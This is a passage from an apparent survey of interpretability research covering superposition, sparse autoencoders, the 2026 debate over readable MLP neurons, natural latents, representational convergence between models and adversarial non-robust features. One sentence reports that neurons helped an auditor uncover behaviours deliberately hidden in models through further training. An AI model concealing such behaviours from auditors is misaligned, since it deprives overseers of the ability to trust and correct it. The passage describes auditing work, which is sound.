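| 10% of the time | 0.031 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

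Dropping a feature causes an error whenever that feature appears. The overlapping arrangements cause errors only when two features appear together, which becomes very rare as p falls. The opposite pair is better than dropping a feature when p is below 4/7 (about 57%). It is also slightly better than the triangle at every p, which fits the observation that opposite pairs come first.

The opposite pair also shows how superposition can make a single number hard to interpret. The second number in h is positive for feature 2 and negative for feature 3. If those features are *cat* and *car*, the number will seem to represent an arbitrary mixture. A neuron that responds to several apparently unrelated things is called a *polysemantic neuron*.

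Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a network uses superposition. The post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* defines superposition by the number of features and dimensions alone. If two neurons store two features along (1, 1) and (1, −1), the features are at right angles and do not interfere with each other, but both neurons respond to both features. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. Barez and colleagues describe superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and Elhage and colleagues were also cautious about extending their results to real networks.

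### Sparse autoencoders

If a model stores more features than it has dimensions, researchers cannot simply read the features off its neurons. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to recover them by training a second network. Its encoder turns an activation h into a list z, which is usually several times longer and mostly zeros. Its decoder then rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of learned directions, the columns of a matrix D that researchers call the dictionary. Training minimises

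‖h − Dz‖² + λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

λ sets the balance between accurate reconstruction, which lowers the squared error, and using few features, which lowers the penalty. The columns of D usually have a fixed length of 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty without using fewer features, by making z tiny and the columns long.

Penalising the sum of the values instead of the number of features in use makes training possible, because a small change to a value rarely changes the count. But it also makes the autoencoder report features as weaker than they are. If a feature is present at strength 1, the autoencoder reports the value z that minimises (1 − z)² + λz, where λ is the weight of the penalty. That value is 1 − λ/2, or 0.9 when λ = 0.2. Some newer versions avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest values, with k commonly between 32 and 150.

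The penalty can also change which features the autoencoder learns. Suppose a model has directions for *animal* and *zebra* at right angles, each of length 1, and text about zebras activates both at strength 1. Describing this activation with two dictionary entries gives a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single entry that points halfway between the two directions gives a penalty of only √2, or about 1.41. The autoencoder therefore gets a lower penalty if its *zebra* entry includes the animal direction and its *animal* entry stays inactive for zebras. Researchers call this *absorption*. It may lead them to mistake the *animal* entry for a general animal detector, although it does not activate for zebras.

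*Splitting* has a similar cause. A larger dictionary has room for separate entries for zebras in zoos and in the wild, and these may replace the single entry for zebras. The size of the dictionary therefore partly determines how many features a model seems to have and how general they are.

Different dictionaries can also do almost equally well on the same objective, so an autoencoder's features depend partly on its random initialisation. Barez and colleagues list this as one limit on how far autoencoder findings generalise. They also report that 10% to 50% of the entries in a poorly tuned dictionary may rarely activate, while others duplicate each other.

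The features can still be useful, and some, like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, passed demanding tests. But an autoencoder can find interpretable features even in a network without superposition, so finding them does not confirm the superposition hypothesis, which motivated the method. One advantage of studying neurons instead is that they are part of the model, and every researcher who examines it finds the same ones.

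### The case for reading neurons directly

The 2026 dispute is about the neurons in a transformer's *MLP blocks*. Each layer has one part that moves information between tokens and an MLP block that processes each token separately. A neuron in this block computes a single number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream.

These neurons once seemed almost impossible to interpret. In a small language model that Anthropic studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 on an interpretability scale. An OpenAI project from the same year found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as the features of sparse autoencoders. They used neurons to trace how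 a model produces an output, without training a second network first.

The debate reached a wider audience in October 2026 through *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. It argues that researchers, including Cammarata, had misread the classic evidence for superposition. The most famous polysemantic neuron, in the image network InceptionV1, responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that both share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. In another early example, which he had found with Chris Olah in 2019, a car feature seemed to be hidden among dog neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination.

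Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. He trained it again at the same size and on the same data, but with more recent improvements to its architecture, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had separate neurons for specific cars. If lack of space led to superposition, neurons in the small versions should have combined unrelated things. However, these results are for an image classifier, and language models have to cover many more subjects.

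Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative outputs separately, as "poles". In his preliminary estimates for the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. He attributes most of the apparent mixtures to what he calls *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron comes to respond to a wider range of inputs step by step during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself". The phrase does not contain the letters "iy", so the finished neuron seems to detect unrelated things unless one knows about the intermediate step, "diy".

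In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published measurements from another model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). The model is a *mixture of experts*, meaning each layer has many small MLP blocks, called experts, and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers kept the strongest 7.8% of outputs from the neurons in the chosen experts (320 of 4,096 in each layer) and set the rest to zero. This raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

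They then used AI agents to investigate neurons and write descriptions of them, and tested the descriptions in several ways:

- A language model that saw only the description judged whether the neuron would respond to a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A language model predicted the neuron's strong outputs token by token. Using these predictions in place of the real outputs undid 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, relative to the most that the researchers considered recoverable.
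- The agents wrote new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% figure comes from an easy test, because even a rough description of a Colorado neuron is enough to distinguish passages about Colorado from random text. Distinguishing them from passages about Utah would be harder. The other two results are more informative because a vague description would not be enough to predict the neuron's exact activations or to write text that activates it more strongly than any natural example. Tigges and colleagues also found that most neurons have only one role, or one that matters far more than the others, but they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

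In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) described neurons by what they add to the residual stream. Earlier work had mostly described them by the inputs that activate them. Shone and Dunlap translated these additions into words with the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists what an internal state makes a model more likely to say. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John" (the program is called John the Ripper). An automated description based on the neuron's inputs did not mention that name.

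Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Each fact involved many neurons, and they usually had to change many of them to make the model get the fact wrong. But those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher could still follow them. This work adds considerably to the case for neurons because it used a different model and method from the Goodfire studies.

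### How many neurons a reader would need

Tigges and colleagues measured the effect of removing weak outputs in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement in 23 open models. It counted how many neurons each model needed per token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. The share of neurons needed fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons rose 36-fold, from about 37,000 to about 1.3 million, so the number needed per token still rose about 20-fold.

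| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These are *dense* models, which use the same MLP blocks for every token. Qwen3.6's figure of 7.8% looks low beside theirs partly because Tigges and colleagues left out one expert that is active for every token. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the share under the original rule rose to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowered the share to 12%.

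The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly one kind of token to an expert, the neurons in that expert have little chance to respond to anything else. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted tokens with a standard grouping method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The test did not include Qwen3.6, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

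These counts show that a large model would not be easy to follow even with a good description of every neuron, since it could need 286,000 neurons for a single token. The counts are still consistent with the claim that single neurons are easy to describe. Many of those neurons probably contribute very little individually, but removing them together raises the loss.

### From readable neurons to understanding

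Several researchers quoted in the MIT Technology Review report questioned how much had changed, according to *Media Monitor*'s summary. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but not a major change in the overall picture. Cammarata himself said that some people had taken his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

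There is no agreed way to calculate a percentage like Hilton's, but the objection rightly distinguishes describing individual neurons from explaining how a network works. In the network that learned modular addition, most neurons follow a simple formula, but researchers could use those formulas to explain the network only after working out what the neurons do together. Describing each neuron is a step towards such an explanation, but working out the network's method from those descriptions may be much harder in a model with a million neurons.

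One obstacle is that superposition may persist in the residual stream even if the neurons are free of it. *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) argues for this combination. The stream needs more compression because it is much narrower than an MLP block and the blocks in all layers share it. In the largest Gemma 3 model, 1.3 million neurons write to a stream of a few thousand numbers, so their output vectors cannot all be at right angles. Linsefors also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the burden of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the gains. A Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into components supports this view, since it found fewer active components in the MLP blocks than there were neurons.

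Connections between neurons are hard to interpret when the stream is crowded. Suppose one neuron adds the vector u to the stream and a later one reads along v. The direct connection between them is the product u·v, which is rarely exactly zero, even if the neurons have nothing to do with each other. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) call such connections *interference weights* if they are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does. Some are large even though the two units they connect are never active together. Turner and colleagues point out that the problem would remain even with a perfect list of features. Anyone trying to understand a model from its weights therefore has to find out which connections matter in practice.

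Another objection concerns unfamiliar inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one of interpretability's original aims was to predict problematic behaviour before anyone had seen it. Tests on ordinary text may not allow such predictions. A neuron output that is weak on nearly all text, and so among the 92.2%, could still be strong and important on a rare prompt. Because the researchers chose the strongest outputs afresh for each token, their method would keep such an output when it mattered, but a description based on ordinary text could easily leave it out.

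The neurons performed reasonably but not exceptionally well in practical tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap used them to detect harmful text. Neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding a neuron's output vector steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through further training. These results show that neurons, like probes and autoencoders, can be useful even without a full explanation of the model.

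### Where one concept ends

Without deciding what any neuron means, another laboratory can re-measure the loss after removing neurons, the number of neurons a model needs, and how strongly a neuron responds to a passage. But the claim that 90% of poles have one main job depends on what counts as one job.

Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if it responds strongly to two distinct concepts and changing those responses affects the model's behaviour related to both. This definition doesn't specify when two concepts count as distinct. For example, the "John" neuron responds to both a computer program and an evangelist but adds a name in either case, so the number of concepts it represents depends on whether we judge by its inputs or its output. Shone and Dunlap's figure of 1% counts only cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time, so it is compatible with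 the older finding that many neurons respond to unrelated inputs at different times.

Cammarata discusses the same difficulty. The numbers depend, for example, on whether closely related idioms in two languages count as one thing, and on how weak responses are treated. One neuron responds strongly to Donald Trump and weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him. Another responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Counting only strong responses, Cammarata estimates from small samples that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. He thinks the exact percentage matters less than why certain things share a neuron.

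Tigges and colleagues rely less on human judgement by grouping a neuron's responses by which other parts of the model cause and use them. They group two passages together if the model processes them through similar connections, even if the passages look unrelated to a person. This is a better criterion for explaining the model, but the researchers still have to decide how similar the connections must be.

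The choice of test inputs also matters. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) measured how neurons in a small code-writing model respond to elements of the Python language, such as "for" loops. Wilam generated the test programs automatically, with features such as variable names, length and nesting in the proportions found in public code. To measure chance variation, Wilam kept the same loops and regenerated the code around them. Changing the proportions of the surrounding features shifted the results by a median of 2.34 times that variation. Comparing each neuron with a cruder measure of its usual behaviour also changed which neurons appeared to respond most. Two researchers could therefore disagree about which neurons represent a loop even if they studied the same model and made no mistakes.

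Explaining mixtures after the fact carries a further risk, because people with enough ingenuity can find something in common between almost any two things. A V shape that links cats and cars might be an example. One check is to test whether the neuron responds to a plain V without a cat or a car. The texts that the agents wrote for Tigges and colleagues provide a similar check, because a description that merely rationalised past examples would be a poor guide to writing new ones. Another check is to give the same raters groups of texts that activate random combinations of neurons, without telling them which groups are which. If they found one main job in 90% of those too, the 90% figure would reflect the raters more than the model. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test Cammarata's estimate.

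## Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

The boundaries between concepts depend partly on how researchers look for them. Under John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*, they also depend heavily on the world itself. Wentworth proposed that (1) only a small part of the detail in most physical systems affects distant things, (2) everyday human concepts are summaries of that part, and (3) many kinds of learner, including machines, will arrive at roughly the same summaries. A gear, for example, contains a vast number of atoms, but its angle is enough to predict what the rest of the gearbox will do.

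If this is right, networks should mostly learn concepts that people already have. A critical review, *Natural Abstractions*, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the claim that a particular piece of mathematics describes those abstractions. The first claim could be true even if the second is false.

### Natural latents

A *latent* is a variable that a model uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, asked when one agent's latent is sure to be translatable into another's. Their two agents, Alice and Bob, both predict a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, which might come from two distant places. The theorem assumes that their predictions agree:

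P_Alice(X₁, X₂) = P_Bob(X₁, X₂)

It also assumes that each agent's latent, Λ, explains everything the two observations have in common. This is the *mediation* condition:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

The *redundancy* condition requires that either observation alone is enough to work out the latent:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A *natural latent* meets both conditions. Temperature is nearly a natural latent for a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. We can find the temperature from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, studying the molecules in one portion gives us almost no further information about the molecules in another.

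If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent Bob uses. Given any value of Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. They are also always equal, and independent quantities that are always equal must be constant. Alice's latent therefore has a single value for each value of Bob's.

No weaker condition would give Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent given X₁, and he could use X₂ for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

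The guarantee is only that Bob's latent determines Alice's. Bob's latent may contain much that Alice's does not, and the two determine each other only if both are natural.

### Two batches of coin tosses

The theorem also has an approximate version. Suppose that each observation leaves at most ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's latent, and that the observations still share ε_med bits of information once Bob's latent is known. Bob's latent then leaves at most ε_med + 2ε_red bits of uncertainty about Alice's.

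In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Carol tosses a coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 tosses. The coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Given the bias, the two batches are independent, so the bias meets the mediation condition exactly. The majority result nearly meets the redundancy condition, because the two batches usually have the same majority. They are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, a range covering 6% of the possible biases. In that range, knowing one batch leaves roughly one bit of uncertainty about the other's majority, so the average over all biases is about 0.06 bits (0.058 by exact calculation). By the theorem, anyone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty left about the majority result.

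In this example, the bias mediates and the majority result is the redundant quantity. A single variable that meets both conditions is harder to find. No finite number of tosses determines the bias exactly, so the exact bias fails the redundancy condition. A rounded bias is easier to recover but explains less of what the two batches share. Without any summary, the batches share about 3.9 bits of information. Approximate results for three summaries follow.

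| Summary of the coin's bias | Uncertainty left after one batch | Information the batches still share |
|---|---|---|
| Above or below one half | 0.04 bits | 2.9 bits |
| Which tenth of the range | 0.3 bits | 1.0 bit |
| Exact value | unlimited | 0 bits |

The first figure is below 0.058 because it concerns the coin's true leaning, not the majority in another random batch. The middle row is a fair compromise but not an exact natural latent. With one toss per batch, even the compromise fails, because a single toss gives very little information about the bias.

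### Where the conditions fail

Many pairs of observations have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if each observation determines the same quantity with certainty and the two share no other information. The error bound also grows with the number of observations, so for 1,000 rolls of a die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 and the last 500 as two observations.

The assumption that the agents agree is also hard to satisfy. The taxi networks from earlier made different predictions once a trip left its usual route, so the theorem does not guarantee that one network's map can be translated into another's. The agents must also divide the world into the same X₁ and X₂.

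Even when the theorem applies, it guarantees only that Bob's latent contains the information. The function that extracts it could be very complicated, and we have seen that a flexible enough translation can find almost any algorithm in a network. The theorem also doesn't prove that learners will use natural latents, though Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons to expect that they will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that mediates, which suits a system with limited room to pass on information. It is also the largest variable that each observation determines, which suits a system that cannot rely on any single input.

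Human cultures provide some evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis, since people can use different concepts to navigate the same sea. A commenter on Wentworth's post *testing the natural abstraction hypothesis project intro* gives the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who track a journey by imagining how a third island moves relative to the stars. Some Western anthropologists thought this island was an emergency harbour, although it sometimes did not exist. The navigators had great difficulty with maps drawn from above.

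Wentworth replied that people's needs affect which natural abstractions they use, so a tribe near the equator may have no concept of snow. But he thinks the available abstractions are roughly discrete, so two people will not have concepts of snow that differ only very slightly. This would explain how people can learn a word from a few examples. The coin example suggests a difficulty with this view, because "which tenth of the range" and "which ninth of the range" are about equally good summaries of the bias, and neither determines the other. Where natural latents are only approximate, there may be many that are nearly equivalent.

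Hu's theory, in which concepts compete to give the shortest description of experience, can better accommodate such changes. Greek astronomers once had separate names for the morning star and the evening star, and later merged them into one object, now called Venus. Hu requires that each part of a description be recoverable from all the other parts together. Two random bits and a third that records whether they differ meet this requirement, since any two determine the third. But no single bit gives any information about another, so the three have no informative latent of Wentworth and Lorell's kind. Hu's theory also explains why a few examples are enough to teach someone the concept *avocado* if the learner already divides up similar experience in a similar way. In a place without horses, *horse* would take a much longer explanation.

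### Neighbours among pictures and captions

None of these arguments shows how similar real networks are. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), the best-known attempt to measure this, proposes that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things.

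An image model and a language model assign their inputs vectors, called *embeddings*, in spaces that have nothing obvious in common. Huh and colleagues therefore compared which items each model places close together. They took pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. For each pair i, they found the k pictures whose embeddings are most similar to picture i, and the k captions most similar to caption i. If A(i) and B(i) are these two sets of neighbours, the score for the pair is

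s(i) = |A(i) ∩ B(i)| / k

and the overall score is the average over all pairs. It is 1 if the two models agree about every neighbour.

Among 78 image models, those that did well on more tasks had higher similarity scores with one another, while weak models differed in various ways. Language models that predicted text better also agreed more with image models. But the highest score between a language model and an image model was only 0.16, meaning that the two shared 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours on average. With 1,024 pairs and k = 10, unrelated models would share about 0.1. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap to a perfect score of 1 is noise or a real difference.

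They suggest several causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger networks are more likely to find the best of them, and networks tend towards simple solutions. They also derived what certain networks would converge to in an idealised world. These networks learn to tell things that occur together from things that do not. At the best solution, the similarity between the embeddings of a and b is

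log [P(a | b) / P(a)] + constant

which is high if seeing b makes a much more likely. Pictures and text would give the same values if both recorded every event without loss. Colours come fairly close, since embeddings based on which colours occur together in images arrange them roughly as language models do, and as people perceive them. Real pictures and sentences do lose information, though. Huh and colleagues mention the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which no photograph conveys.

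### Comparing the scores with chance

Several groups repeated these measurements in 2026. One of them, Gröger, Wen and Brbić, found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* two ways in which larger models can look more similar without being so. First, centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure that compares the similarities between all items at once, gives unrelated embeddings a score that grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of items, so wider models score higher by chance. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model give 768 pairs to choose from, and deeper models give more, so their best score can also be higher by chance.

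To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. Many shuffles show which scores arise by chance. If τ is the value that only 5% of them exceed, the corrected score is

max[(s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0]

For example, a score of 0.16 with τ = 0.02 becomes 0.14. They applied this adjustment to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured with CKA, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured by the overlap between neighbours. They concluded that models converge on which things are near one another, but not on the overall arrangement or the exact distances. They wrote that the global trend "largely disappears", which is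 about the strongest claim these figures support, since a correlation of 0.45 remains.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubted that the surviving agreement is very local. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 are about 1% of the collection, so both models may match a picture to the same poor neighbour because the collection contains nothing closer. In a larger collection, an image model may find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car. When the researchers enlarged the collection from 1,024 to 15 million, the score for one pair of models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score stayed stable if the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection, and scores between models of the same kind also held up. This is good evidence that vision and language models share broad categories and organise the details differently.

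Two later papers differ on how far this agreement extends. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that, after correction for chance, models increasingly agree about both global and local relations. Its global measure uses a *spanning tree*, a set of links that connects all the items. But *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) found that overlap between such trees mostly repeats the overlap between single nearest neighbours, so it adds little independent evidence. The same paper attributes the fall in agreement for large collections at least partly to the fixed number of neighbours, which covers shorter distances as a collection grows. This explanation is compatible with Koepke and colleagues' reading, because models with the same representation would agree at short distances too.

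The choice of test data also matters. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that an embedding depends on the input as much as on the model, so model capacity alone is unlikely to explain alignment. Koepke and colleagues had found that the rise in alignment with language ability levels off in recent models. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models and found that the trend depended on the captions. The correlation between general knowledge and similarity to an image model was 0.46 with Wikipedia captions and 0.66 with detailed captions that people had written for the purpose. It was still 0.59 after they cut the detailed captions to a tenth of their length, so length was not the main reason for the difference. With only 21 models, the margins of error are wide (about 0.04 to 0.74 for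 the Wikipedia captions and 0.32 to 0.85 for the full detailed captions), so the difference is uncertain. Similarity did not correlate significantly with skill at mathematics.

Herbst and colleagues also supplied something to compare the scores with.

| Comparison | Test items | Share of ten neighbours in common | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated embeddings | 1,024 | 0.01 | Gröger and colleagues |
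| Best language and image models in 2024 | Wikipedia | 0.16 | Huh and colleagues |
| One language and one image model | 1,024 from Wikipedia | 0.135 | Koepke and colleagues |
| The same two models | 15 million from the web | 0.008 | Koepke and colleagues |
| Text-embedding and image models | 1,024 with clear captions | above 0.3 | Herbst and colleagues |
| Two image models | 1,024 from Wikipedia | up to 0.54 | Herbst and colleagues |

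With clear captions, separately trained models scored higher than CLIP, a model trained to bring pictures and their captions together. So two embedding spaces can be good for matching pictures with captions without agreeing much about neighbours. The agreement also seems to occupy a small part of each space, since about 100 dimensions captured most of it, while the language models had between 1,536 and 5,120.

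### Translation without a dictionary

If two spaces arrange the same things in the same way, one could match their points without being told which ones correspond. Suppose one model places *cat* and *dog* 2 units apart, *dog* and *car* 5 apart, and *cat* and *car* 6 apart, and another model has three unlabelled points with the same distances between them. Only one matching preserves all three distances. If the distances were equal, all six matchings would fit, so the method depends on irregularities in the arrangement.

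Koepke and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Jha and others for translating between embedding spaces without paired examples. It relies on *cycle consistency*, meaning that translating a point into the other space and back should return it to where it started. Cycle consistency alone is not enough, because one translator could swap cats and dogs and the other could swap them back. The translated points must also fit the way points are arranged in the second space.

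Successful translation would be stronger evidence of shared structure than a similarity score, because the translator is given no matched pairs. But Koepke and colleagues object that such results come from restricted settings and do not extend to realistic collections of pictures and text. One study that matched images with words, for instance, used sets of 100 categories. Koepke and colleagues also measured the most agreement on broad categories, so translation could succeed on those and still fail on details.

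### How people and models describe abstract words

Similarity between machines does not show that they share our concepts. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) compared 21 language models with people on abstract words such as "justice", which do not refer to a single thing one can point to. They repeated two psychological studies in which people listed the properties and situations that a word brought to mind. In the first, answers fell into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and other internal states, social life, and association with other words. Chlapanis and colleagues calculated how often each word drew answers from each category, then correlated the models' figures with people's across the words. They also repeated a third study, in which people rated how strongly words relate to 14 dimensions, such as colour, emotion and time.

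| Task | Words | Best model's correlation with people | Correlation between groups of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| List four properties | 293 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| List five properties | 235 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| Rate 14 dimensions | 751 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

In the first study, models produced too many word associations and too few answers about emotions and internal states. Larger models were better at rating words but not reliably better at listing properties. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78% of the human figure for ratings and 32% for properties, so the contrast was not due to different words. The models therefore have much of the relevant information but use it differently when not asked for it directly. In sparse autoencoders for two Gemma 3 models, at least one feature correlated with people's ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8 for most dimensions, which also suggests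 that the models have this information.

Another language model sorted the answers into categories, which could have distorted the results. When two of the researchers sorted a sample themselves, the average correlation changed by only 0.014, though the two agreed on just 69% of the answers. The human figures come from comparing averages over groups of people, and one person's answers would probably match the group less well. A model may therefore be less unusual as an individual than it appears in the table. But individual variation cannot explain why the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

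### Who supplied the categories

Where machines and people do share concepts, the machines may have learned them from people rather than from the world itself. Language models learn from text in which people have already sorted things into cats, dogs and cars, and many image models learn from labels that people chose. A network that learns these categories may not have found them without human guidance.

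Some of the evidence fits this explanation. In Huh and colleagues' measurements, CLIP, which learns from captions, matched language models more closely than other image models did. The tests also use captions, so they favour the distinctions that people put into words. Huh and colleagues also point out that researchers often set out to build systems that reason as people do, and may keep the designs that succeed. Some researchers have retrained an image model on people's similarity judgements, which makes the human contribution explicit.

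Labels cannot be the whole explanation, because Huh and colleagues cite work in which image models resembled language models whether or not they were trained with labels or text. But even when a photograph has no label, someone chose what to photograph and how to frame it. Models could also agree because they were trained on the same data, which may have little to do with either people or the world. Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that overlapping training text may partly explain why their models resembled one another. They also found that versions without the later stages of training were moderately closer to people, so some of what the models share may come from how companies turn a text predictor into an assistant.

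Systems that learn without human examples provide a cleaner test. In modular addition, for instance, networks with different architectures learned to represent numbers as angles. This supports convergence among machines, but few people would add two numbers that way. Arithmetic also has an exact structure that most everyday categories lack. Chess is a richer case, because AlphaZero learned it without human games and people have a large chess vocabulary to compare with its concepts.

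## Why a machine concept may have no human name

A concept that a network uses may lack a human name for several reasons, only some of which prevent people from understanding it. The concept may depend on details that people cannot see, or people may see the details but have no word for the combination. Researchers may have looked for one direction where the network uses several together, or named something that is not a single concept. Machines that exchange messages or training data may also develop a code that no person helped to devise.

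### Signals that people do not perceive

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a network get it wrong. A person still sees a dog in an altered photograph, but the network labels it a cat. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that many of these errors come from real patterns in the data that people do not notice. Researchers had mostly treated such errors as faults in the network.

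Their definitions treat a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number, which averages zero over all images. The label y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero after someone makes the most damaging alteration δ that a small limit allows:

average of min y·f(x + δ) > 0

A *non-robust feature* is useful on normal images, but small alterations can reverse its relation to the label.

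A pattern can be reliable but invisible to people, as an invented example shows. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose a picture of a cat has a certain half of these numbers raised by 0.01 and the other half lowered by 0.01, and a picture of a dog has the reverse. Each number also varies randomly by about 0.2, so nobody could see the pattern. But a network can add the numbers in one half and subtract those in the other. The result averages about +31 for cats and −31 for dogs and varies randomly by only about 11, so its sign identifies the animal correctly 99.7% of the time. Shifting every number in a typical cat picture by 0.02 toward the dog pattern, about five of 255 brightness levels, gives it the total of a typical dog picture.

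To find out whether real collections contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on the original pictures.
2. For each training picture, they chose a new class, either at random or by a fixed rule, such as turning every dog into a cat.
3. They altered the picture slightly to make the classifier assign it to the new class.
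4. They labelled the altered picture with that class, so that to a person it looked mislabelled.
5. They trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on normal pictures with the correct labels.

They did the same with a subset of ImageNet.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95.3% | 96.6% |
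| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The last row is the best evidence, although its figures are the lowest. Under the fixed rule, every picture labelled "cat" visibly shows a dog, so a classifier that learned from what people can see would call normal dogs cats and score below chance. The new classifier must have learned largely from the invisible alterations, and what it learned also applied to unaltered pictures.

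For a classifier, ears and a tail have no special status as signs of a cat compared with any other equally predictive pattern. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of such models cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model.

### Features, bugs and overlaps

Goh (2019) soon tested these results in *Robust Feature Leakage*, part of a discussion in the journal *Distill*. Goh suspected that the alterations had also added faint traces of robust features, the kind people can see, and trained a simple linear classifier that could use only ten robust features. With the randomly chosen classes, it reached 23.5% accuracy on normal pictures, so some of the original 63.3% may have come from such traces. With the fixed rule, it reached only 6.8%, below chance, so Goh found no sign of the problem there.

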